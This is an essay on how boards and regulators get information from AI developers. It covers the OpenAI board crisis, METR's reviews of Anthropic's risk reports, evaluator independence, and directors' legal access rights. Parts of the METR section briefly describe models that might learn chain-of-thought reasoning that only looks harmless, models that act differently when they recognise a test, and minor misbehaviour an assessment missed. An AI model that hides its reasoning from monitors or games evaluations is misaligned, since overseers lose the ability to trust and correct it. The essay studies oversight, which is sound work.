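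The review also had a limited purpose. WilmerHale reported to a committee that had to decide whether to endorse Altman's return. OpenAI published only a summary of the findings, which gives no verdict on individual allegations, such as the one about GPT-4 Turbo. Readers therefore can't tell whether WilmerHale checked Murati's story with Kwon and found it false, found it true but not serious enough, or left it unresolved. Sutskever said in his deposition that he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to judge it.

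He did agree with the main criticism of the directors, calling the process rushed and blaming their inexperience in board matters. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, was harsher and described the dismissal as "amateur city", according to WIRED. Nadella had sided with Altman at the time, but he also testified that nobody had ever made clear to him what the lack of candour was. The directors would have found it much easier to keep his support if they had been able to tell him.

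The trial did not settle who was right, so the testimony remains sworn evidence that no court has accepted or rejected. On 18 May 2026 a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors took less than two hours and never got past the first question on the verdict form. Musk promised to appeal. Even a verdict on the merits might not have settled whether Altman had been candid, because Musk's claims were about OpenAI's charitable purpose and the company's profits.

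### How much three complaints are worth

When Altman testified, Musk's lawyer cited seven former OpenAI officials who had called him untrustworthy, according to DW. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely each of them would have been to complain about an honest chief executive, and on whether they formed their opinions separately.

Suppose a director thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the chief executive is misleading the board. In 100 such cases, 20 chief executives would be guilty and 80 innocent. Suppose also that a hostile colleague would complain about 90 per cent of the guilty ones and 60 per cent of the innocent ones. That would produce 18 justified complaints and 48 unjustified ones. Since only 18 of the 66 complaints are justified, hearing one should raise the director's estimate from 20 to 27 per cent.

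A neutral colleague also complains about a guilty chief executive 90 per cent of the time, but about an innocent one only 10 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other combinations of sources.

| What the director hears | Guilty cases, of 20 | Innocent cases, of 80 | Belief in misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile source | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Three hostile sources repeating one person | 18 | 48 | 27% |
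| Three independent hostile sources | 14.6 | 17.3 | 46% |
| One neutral source | 18 | 8 | 69% |

Three people who repeat one person's story add no evidence for it, even if they sincerely believe it. Three independent but hostile sources are worth less than one neutral source, and it would take six to be worth more.

OpenAI's directors heard from both Sutskever and Murati, but Sutskever's memo relied mainly on Murati's screenshots, and he told the court that the two had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". It isn't known whether any director treated the memo and the conversations with Murati as separate confirmation, but doing so would have meant counting much of the same evidence twice.

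In some ways, the example understates the strength of the directors' evidence. Murati wanted Altman to stay, so she was probably less likely than a hostile source to complain without cause. If she would have complained about an innocent chief executive 30 per cent of the time, her word alone should have raised a director's belief to 43 per cent. Screenshots are also harder to invent than complaints, although someone who picks a few dozen from years of messages can make almost any manager look bad. The directors also had their own experience of Altman, which did not depend on either informant.

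A neutral witness is most useful for checking what a hostile witness has said. Suppose the director has heard one complaint from a hostile source and thinks it 27 per cent likely to be true. The director then asks a neutral colleague who saw the same events. The director's estimate should rise to 77 per cent if the colleague confirms the complaint, and fall to 4 per cent if the colleague saw nothing wrong.

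Fear makes a denial less informative. If the neutral colleague is so afraid of the chief executive that they would admit to seeing misconduct only half the time, their denial should lower the director's belief only to 17 per cent. A confirmation would still raise it to 65 per cent. Directors who have heard that staff are frightened should therefore treat silence as weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

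### What the directors could have checked quietly

The directors had reasons to hurry. Altman had just tried to remove Toner from the board, and dismissing him required the votes of all four directors who wanted him gone. If a friend of his had replaced her, they would have had only three of the six votes. They also had reason to believe he would fight back if he learned of their discussions. But they could have made several checks without revealing those discussions to anyone new.

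The simplest check was to trace the evidence. In an afternoon, a director could have gone through the memo with Sutskever and noted who had seen each event and who had supplied each screenshot. This would have shown that most of the evidence came from Murati and that the Y Combinator story was third-hand. Murati already knew about the complaints, so a director could also have asked her for whole conversations instead of screenshots.

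The directors could check some of the allegations against records. They could search their own emails and minutes for any notice of ChatGPT's launch, and an outside lawyer could look up who legally owned the Startup Fund. To check the GPT-4 Turbo allegation without singling out that release, a director could have asked for the safety board's records on the last five releases.

Interviews were riskier, because each new person might tell Altman. If each had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, five interviews would have carried a 41 per cent risk of exposure. The directors would have learned most from the first neutral witness, so a sensible compromise was to interview one or two people who had seen important events themselves. Yoon was an obvious candidate, because she had been in the room with Murati and Altman. Former employees were another possibility, since Altman no longer controlled their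 careers, though some would have had grudges or loyalties.

After that, with the evidence safe, the directors could have put the allegations to Altman, as WorldCom's audit committee did with its finance chief. He might have explained some of them, and the rest would have been easier to defend to Nadella and the staff. Instead, the directors' case rested largely on private messages from an executive who did not want to be publicly associated with it. They could hardly have explained the case in detail without exposing her, which may be one reason they explained so little.

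## Can outside experts learn enough and stay independent?

An outside expert could be the kind of neutral witness OpenAI's directors needed in 2023, but outsiders know less than staff about a company's models, and those who know the most have often worked for an AI developer or benefit from one. The best evidence on whether outsiders can learn enough and stay independent comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that has repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's accounts of its own risks.

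### A question METR asked twice

In August 2025 Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that later contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the report's argument and planned redactions. The team saw the full text, an internal critique by Anthropic staff and sample data from the company's tests, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic decided what to redact, and a non-disclosure agreement let it check METR's review before publication, though it made no changes to the review.

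METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. Some concerned the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions, but if training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to write reasoning that only looks harmless. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models' reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

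Anthropic seems not to have known the answer until METR pressed for it, and nothing suggests that the company meant to mislead anyone. A director could have asked the chief executive the same question, but would probably have accepted the first reply.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether theirs would match. Anthropic advertised for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. One interview is very little checking, and METR conceded at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer that tried to game the review. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk from these models was low.

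### Sixteen members of staff

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of 16 staff about their use of the model. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material for a review, and METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

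Skip-level access can reveal what staff think, but an overseer still needs some way to find out whether they are right. In a 2025 experiment by METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. A director who had interviewed all 16 in private would have heard the same sincere mistake. Interviewing too few staff can also miss a minority view. If one employee in six would answer "yes" to a question, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. A larger sample would reduce that risk, but it would not help if staff misjudge what they are asked about.

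In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. A board that asked only whether METR agreed would have missed the more useful finding that Anthropic's argument did not support its conclusion. According to the review, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions. But the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

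METR also reviewed Anthropic's separate report on whether Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, this time from an unredacted copy. It found some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it was more confident of this because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Directors do not have that evidence when they decide whether to approve a release.

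Staff opinion can also overstate AI's power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for seeming to claim a fourfold productivity gain from a later model without publishing the survey's details or explaining what the figure meant. The writer doubted the figure but still thought careful surveys of employees and managers were among the best ways to measure such gains.

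### Twice as fast

METR's next project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how they used and monitored them. They could not veto the report, which METR published in May, but they could redact their own information. Any of them could also have withdrawn partway through without METR telling the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

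METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some of its judgments and the design of the project. It contested few redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though an official who supervises all four would probably find such comparisons especially useful.

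In the autumn METR published three more pieces of work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it made no redactions.

The other two pieces came from a much deeper look at how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to examine internal data and interview staff. METR put in the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast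 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

In August Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible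 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public sentence may have been literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2, and METR noticed that it was softer than the private one because it had both versions. But METR may not have told Anthropic's directors anything new. The company's policy requires executives to share the risk report with the board, so the directors may well have read the private version in August.

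Readers outside Anthropic could not check METR's reasoning. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a reasonable concern. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

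Anthropic has since promised METR better terms. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported in October that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish and limited its redactions to categories fixed in advance, and METR may say whether it thinks a redaction is justified. But one of these categories is information about model architectures, so some of the most informative evidence may stay secret.

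### If an overseer chose the reviewer

METR did all of this work with the companies' consent. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office, but in these reviews it did not report to a regulator or a board.

If a board's safety committee appointed the reviewer, redactions would matter less, because the directors could read the evidence in confidence. The committee could choose the questions, ask for answers before a release decision, and select interviewees at random instead of relying on volunteers. During METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, the company could decline individual requests. A reviewer working for the board could report a refusal the same day to directors who can dismiss the chief executive. A regulator with the legal power to appoint experts could also penalise the company for refusing.

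Having an overseer appoint the reviewer would also have drawbacks. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues, but they would probably be more guarded with someone who reports to the board or a regulator. A company may also give an appointed reviewer only what the rules require, whereas Brinsa notes that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected. The public might also learn less, because directors have no obvious reason to publish a critical report. The board could address this by agreeing at the start that the reviewer will publish a shorter version.

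There are also few suitable reviewers. Gyges (2026) points out in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, and thinks METR could not even record what the company is doing, let alone check it. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a general inspector, but a weaker one to having it examine a single argument, since in 2025 one follow-up question was enough to change Anthropic's report.

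### Money, jobs and friends

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies. However, several of them give it free tokens (the units of text they charge for when customers use a model), which it uses in its research. Gyges thinks these tokens are worth millions of dollars and that METR is not independent if it accepts them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator that works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's laptops depends on it operationally to some extent. Accenture, a consultancy that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, has a more obvious commercial interest, because in December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Anthropic's models.

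Some critics worry more about METR's donors. Gyges traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The programme got its money from Coefficient Giving, a funder of AI safety work whose main backers have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the RAND money would end up, but admits having no proof.

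Bass (2026) made a more sweeping accusation in a post on X. By Bass's figures, which nobody seems to have checked, a foundation that supports much of this field owns Anthropic shares that rose from $500 million to more than $7 billion in about sixteen months. Bass argues that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, and that the same money pays for alarming stories about AI, which create demand for evaluators. Bass's claim that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" is overstated, since METR takes no pay from the company, but a donor's interests can influence an organisation without instructions.

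METR's findings only partly answer these suspicions. METR published the November assessment shortly before Anthropic listed its shares, and the finding that the company had understated its acceleration was embarrassing. But investors may have been pleased to learn that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast. People alarmed about AI might also have been inclined to believe a high figure. The criticism of the staff survey is better evidence of independence, because it is hard to see how a shareholder would have gained from it.

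People also move between evaluators and AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes close links among the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that sets standards for AI evaluation. For example, Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also worked at OpenAI. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accounting firm with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

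In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), Bak-Coleman criticizes the forum's written standard on independence. The standard's employment check overlooks recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, so an evaluator could negotiate a well-paid job with a company while reviewing it. The standard lets donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Bak-Coleman also argues that no such standard can remove an evaluator's fear of losing access next time.

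Rules could fix some of these problems. An overseer could ban job talks during a review and for a year afterwards, and make evaluators disclose their donors' holdings. American law already bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. Friendships and shared beliefs are harder to regulate, because most people who can evaluate these models learned how in the same small field. A rule that excluded everyone with ties to that field would exclude most of the people who would have known to ask Anthropic about its training.

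### Churchill's professor

An expert with no financial conflict of interest can still mislead an overseer. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist, was Winston Churchill's friend for decades and his personal scientific adviser during the Second World War. *Science and Government* (1961), by the novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow, presents him as a cautionary example.

Snow's first example was radar. In 1935 a British government committee under the scientist Henry Tizard was looking for a defence against bombers, and it gave radar priority. Lindemann joined at Churchill's urging and pressed for other ideas, including infrared detection and mines that would drift down on parachutes. The quarrels became so bad that two members resigned, and the government re-formed the committee without Lindemann.

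The second example came in March 1942, when Churchill was prime minister. Lindemann calculated that bombing could make about a third of Germans homeless. Tizard thought his estimate of the destruction was five times too high, and the physicist Patrick Blackett thought it was six times. According to Snow, a postwar survey showed that it had been ten times too high. Snow concluded that it is dangerous to give one scientist power among non-scientists, however good the scientist is, because the others can't spot a mistake.

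Snow admired Tizard and had used his papers, so he was not neutral. The physicist R. V. Jones, a former student of Lindemann's who had explained the German radio beams to Churchill in 1940, thought Snow had exaggerated Lindemann's opposition to radar. The air force had received its order to bomb German cities six weeks before Lindemann's calculation, so he supported that policy but did not start it.

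Lindemann had also checked the air force's claims for Churchill, much as METR checked Anthropic's for readers of its reports. In 1941 he had an assistant, David Bensusan-Butt, compare bomber crews' claims with photographs taken during their raids. Of the crews who said they had attacked their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. The air force had believed its bombing was far more accurate. Lindemann exposed this serious error but made one himself the next year, and Churchill lacked the training to tell which advice was sound.

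Churchill did better when a second expert was present. In June 1943 Lindemann told ministers he doubted the Germans had a long-range rocket. Jones argued at the same meeting that the rocket was real, and the ministers decided to bomb the research station at Peenemünde. In 1942, by contrast, Tizard had sent his objections to Lindemann and the air minister, but he had little influence with Churchill by then.

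### When a second adviser helps

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan studied when a decision-maker benefits from a second adviser. Both advisers in their model know the truth, but each wants the decision to go somewhat further in one direction than the truth justifies. If both lean the same way, hearing both is no better than hearing only the less biased one. If they lean in opposite directions, hearing both is better, as long as at least one is not too extreme.

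Suppose a model needs no further testing, four weeks of it or, rarely, sixteen. The director's advisers know which, but the director does not. One adviser, an executive, always wants three weeks less testing than the model needs. If the model needs four weeks, the executive wants one. Zero is closer to one than four is, so the executive says that no testing is needed. The director then cannot tell whether the model needs no more testing or four weeks of it. A second executive with the same preference would give the same answer.

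Now suppose the second adviser is an outsider who wants the director to wait three weeks longer than the model needs. If the model needs four weeks, the outsider wants seven, and objects when the executive says none. The director does not know whether the right answer is four or sixteen, and settles on seven. The executive wanted one week, and would have done better to admit that the model needs four. The outsider would not dispute an honest "four", because disputing it might lead the director to wait sixteen weeks.

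The outsider also has a reason not to object to everything. If the model needs no delay, the outsider would still prefer three weeks, but an objection would lead to seven. Zero is closer to three than seven is, so the outsider keeps quiet. The director can therefore believe an executive whom the outsider does not contradict.

This depends on the strong assumptions that both advisers are perfectly informed, that the second hears what the first has said, that neither is penalized for lying, and that the director knows the direction and size of each one's bias. Real experts overlook things, so a second one with the same bias can still help by noticing what the first missed. Fear for their reputation may also keep real advisers more honest than those in the model. But overseers often do not know their advisers' biases, which is a good reason to make evaluators disclose their donors, former employers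 and friends.

The result makes some conflicts of interest look less harmful than others. If Gyges is right that METR is too close to Anthropic, a board that consults METR as well as its executives will get little extra candour, though METR may still catch honest mistakes. If METR's staff are too alarmed about AI, as Bass believes, their bias is opposed to that of executives who want to launch. That could make them good second advisers on a release, provided the directors know about the bias. By contrast, the retired general and the historian who urged President Bush to send more troops to Iraq in 2006 both leaned the same way.

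Krishna and Morgan also found that advisers with opposite biases may reveal everything if the first can reply to the second. This is another reason, besides fairness, to give executives a right of reply.

Who counts as an opposing adviser depends on the question. Anthropic's leaders and METR's staff may disagree about whether a model is ready for release, but they broadly agree that advanced AI could be catastrophic. A board that hears only from them has heard mostly one side on how likely a catastrophe is. It should also consult someone like Bak-Coleman, who calls predictions that AI will destroy humanity "crank claims", and then let METR respond. Even a sceptic who is wrong about the danger may notice a weak test that everyone else accepted because they already believed the result.

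## What access directors and regulators already have

Boards can arrange most of the interviews and outside reviews described so far without a new law. Directors of American AI developers can already read almost any company record, and a board can hire its own experts and tell executives to make staff available. Officials have less power. They can demand documents and, in some places, testimony, but no AI law in California, New York or the European Union lets them interview staff privately, as nuclear and workplace inspectors can.

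### What a director can read

Delaware law governs the boards of OpenAI's commercial company, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, and Meta wrote its 2025 board guidelines under the same law. Under section 220 of the state's corporation law, as CounselStack reproduces it, any director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for a purpose reasonably related to the job. If executives refuse, the director can go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Shareholders mostly have to make do with formal documents, such as minutes and board papers. A director's access is "virtually unfettered", according to Manwaring (2016), in *When May a Director Inspect the Company's Books and Records?*

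A director who doubts a summary of a safety test can therefore ask for the researcher's original note. The same right lets directors compare notes with board papers, as suggested earlier. The main limit is on very broad requests. In Chammas v. NavLink (2016), the court distinguished company records from everyday messages. Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Director Right To Information* advises directors to ask for what they need rather than for "all communications". This limit could matter at an AI developer, where a researcher may mention a first doubt about a test only in a chat message.

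Section 220 covers records and does not mention interviews, so a director who finds a puzzling result in the files has no statutory right to make the researcher explain it. The board as a whole does have that power, because the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts the company's business under the board's direction. A majority of the board, which at Anthropic would be four of the seven votes, can instruct the chief executive to let directors meet staff.

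Under the same section, whoever holds a majority of the votes can usually remove a director without giving a reason. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of its votes, so a Meta director who insisted on interviewing the company's researchers would depend on his willingness to keep that director on the board, as well as on the law.

### Whom a director may rely on

Section 141(e) fully protects directors who rely in good faith on information that officers or employees present to the company. The protection is the same whether a report comes from a junior researcher or the chief executive. Directors may also rely on outside experts on matters they reasonably believe to be within the experts' competence, provided the experts were selected "with reasonable care by or on behalf of the corporation".

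This wording favours consulting experts formally. A biologist clearly qualifies if the board's safety committee hires them to review a weapons test, but may not if one director phones them, because the company did not choose them. A researcher's private remark to a director may also not count as something presented to the company. The director can deal with both problems by having the board appoint the expert and by putting the researcher's point in the minutes.

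The protection also gives directors who accept the chief executive's account in good faith the same defence as directors who spend a week with the safety team, so asking nothing is fairly safe. Directors have a legal reason to look further mainly when they have no system for learning about a serious danger, or when they ignore a clear warning.

### Boards that waited to be told

In 2015 an outbreak of listeria in ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination in its plants, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's lawsuit against the directors go ahead. According to the passage of the ruling quoted by the law firm Skadden (2019), a board must make a good-faith effort to set up a reasonable system for monitoring such risks, although directors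 have wide discretion over its design.

Two years later, in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the Court of Chancery applied this rule to Boeing and allowed shareholders to pursue the directors over two 737 MAX crashes that had killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and that the audit committee never mentioned the 737 MAX's safety between the plane's development and its grounding in 2019. They also alleged that management reported on safety when it chose to and mostly passed on favourable news, and that a former director had said the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. The judge decided only whether the case could continue, so these remained allegations. The parties settled for $237.5 million and reforms.

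Under the settlement, Boeing created a board committee for aerospace safety and a safety organisation that reports to both the committee and the chief engineer. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers repairing rivets had removed four bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and in August 2026 the same judge dismissed the case. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) explains that the directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and that the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Managers had told them about supplier defects, debris left in aircraft and faulty record-keeping. Directors who try in good faith to run a reasonable system have met their duty, even if the system misses something.

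The three rulings give directors a legal reason to demand regular safety reports, but not to speak with the people who do the work. Boeing's board received most of its information from management and still won its case. Much of the reporting had nothing to do with the causes of the blowout. A visitor to the factory might have learned by asking that nobody on the job that day had experience opening and closing door plugs. But the directors already knew that Boeing had lost many experienced workers, so a visit might only have made a familiar problem more vivid. The committee did plan for some members to join a factory inspection, which took place 13 days after the accident.

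Delaware judges also treat breaking the law differently from taking a business risk. Zurn cited an earlier court's statement that no Delaware case had held directors liable solely for failing to monitor business risk. Much of what worries safety researchers, such as a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, may not break any law. California has narrowed this gap by requiring large developers to comply with their own published safety frameworks. A director who ignores evidence that the company has broken its framework therefore takes a greater legal risk than one who ignores a vaguer danger.

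### What companies promise their directors

The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to adopt governance guidelines that cover directors' access to management and, where appropriate, to independent advisers. Companies must also post the guidelines on their websites, according to an SEC notice on the exchange's rules. The exchange leaves the content to each board. Under one common formula, directors may contact any employee but are asked to avoid disrupting the business and to copy the chief executive on written messages where appropriate. Copying the chief executive prevents a back channel, but it also lets the chief executive see which researcher the director has been writing to.

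Alphabet and Meta list their shares on Nasdaq, which has no such rule, but both publish guidelines. Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, revised in January 2026, give directors access to "management and employees as needed to fulfill their duties". The board and each of its committees can hire advisers at the company's expense without asking or telling management first. Alphabet describes the guidelines as a flexible framework, not binding obligations, so a director whom executives refused access would have to raise the matter with the board.

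Meta encourages contact more, but only with management. Under its *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025), directors "are encouraged to speak directly to any member of management" about questions or concerns. This does not cover working-level safety researchers. The guidelines do not forbid directors from approaching them, but a director who did so would have no written encouragement to cite if an executive complained. Meta's board and committees can also hire independent advisers.

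Alphabet expects directors who meet people involved with the company to coordinate with management, and Meta requires directors to keep confidential any non-public information they receive in that role. A director can still ask an outside scientist a general question, such as how a test for deception could go wrong. The board would first need to appoint the scientist as an adviser before the director could share the company's own results.

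Staff have fewer published ways to reach directors. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about breaches of its Preparedness Framework or about how the company carries it out. The second category could cover a researcher who thinks a test is weak. But the company investigates these concerns itself, and the framework does not guarantee that a director will read them. Anthropic promises to include a board member among the recipients when a report concerns the executive in charge of its safety policy.

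Meta employees can anonymously report suspected breaches of law, accounting rules and company policies through a hotline called SpeakUp, according to Meta's *Corporate Governance Enhancements* (2025). Listed companies must provide a route for accounting complaints, but Alphabet's guidelines set out no equivalent for safety concerns. Both companies invite shareholders to write to directors, and many AI researchers own shares, so they could raise concerns that way. However, company staff open the mail first and may decline to forward letters they consider irrelevant.

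### The terms OpenAI accepted in 2025

OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California before it could restructure in October 2025, because a charity controlled the company and both officials supervise charities. The attorneys general kept the Safety and Security Committee under that charity, the OpenAI Foundation. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the commercial company's.

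That separation makes Kolter more independent of the business, but it weakens his claim to information, since section 220 gives directors access to the records of their own corporation. The terms partly make up for this: he may attend all meetings of the commercial company's board and its committees as an observer, and he receives the information its directors get about safety and security. But if executives leave a researcher's warning out of the board papers, he receives the same incomplete papers as the directors. To find the warning, he would have to use the committee's power to require reports from the company's leadership, or persuade the leadership to let him talk to the researcher.

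The attorneys general kept powers of their own. California's can investigate whether a charity is serving its purposes and can order people to appear and produce records under oath. This power is stronger than any in the state's AI law, but it exists to protect charitable assets. An attorney general could fairly easily connect a reckless release to the Foundation's mission of safety, but would find it harder to justify using the power for routine conversations about test methods.

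### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Most safety researchers would probably qualify, but a contractor or a product engineer who noticed something alarming would not. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation.

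A developer may not use a contract to silence covered employees, or punish them for speaking up, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Employees can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with authority to investigate.

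Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must give monthly updates to each person who makes a report. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in the report.

This is the closest thing in American law to a guaranteed path from a safety researcher to a board, but it is slow. If the company shares reports only once a quarter, a concern will wait about six weeks on average and could wait three months, by which time the model may be on sale. Executives also receive the reports, unless they are the ones accused. The law gives directors no right to question the person who wrote a report, and doing so may be impossible if the report was anonymous.

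Officials get information mainly through filings. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The maximum penalty under the act is $1 million per violation. The act gives no official a right to interview a researcher privately or to send an expert into the company. The attorney general can subpoena testimony under general investigative powers and hire experts to interpret the evidence, but a subpoenaed researcher will bring a lawyer and is unlikely to speculate.

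New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Like SB 53, it contains no right to private interviews. It also has no whistleblower channel of its own, so staff must rely on New York's labour law. That law protects current and former employees, and some contractors, who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. It covers more people than SB 53, but it does not require anyone to pass the reports to directors.

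### The European Union

The European Commission has stronger powers over models than any American state, but not stronger powers to speak with the people who build them. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office and has been able to fine developers under those rules since August 2026.

Article 90 allows a scientific panel of independent experts to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The Commission may then investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from the developer if the panel needs it to do its work.

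Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents that the act requires developers to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The developer responds as a company, possibly through its lawyers, so several people may have edited the reply. The Commission can press for details, as METR did with Anthropic, and fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

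Article 92 lets the AI Office conduct its own evaluation of a model if documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and demand access to the model, including its source code. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

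None of these articles lets an official interview an employee or compel one to answer. The Digital Services Act (2022), which covers online platforms, does let the European Commission interview anyone who consents and, during an inspection, ask a platform's staff for explanations. The AI Act leaves the detailed procedure for evaluations to separate Commission rules, which can settle how appointed experts work but cannot create a power to compel staff to answer.

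A researcher can approach the AI Office through a confidential reporting channel that it opened in November 2025. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including former staff and contractors, who report breaches of the AI Act. But the directive operates through member states' employment laws, and most of the relevant researchers work in California or London. Someone dismissed in San Francisco would probably get little help from it.

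### The government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have technical staff who test models before and after release. Both rely on agreements with the developers, as METR does, and neither has statutory power to demand a model or an interview. Their testers may learn a good deal from talking with a company's engineers about an evaluation, but the company decides which engineers take part. It can also end the arrangement, so an institute that embarrassed a developer could lose access just before the next important release.

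The table compares these powers as they stand in December 2026.

| Overseer | Right to speak with staff | Right to hire experts | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One director | None in Delaware law; company guidelines may allow it | None alone | May read almost any record for a proper purpose |
| A board majority | Can order executives to make staff available | Yes, at the company's expense | Shareholders can remove directors |
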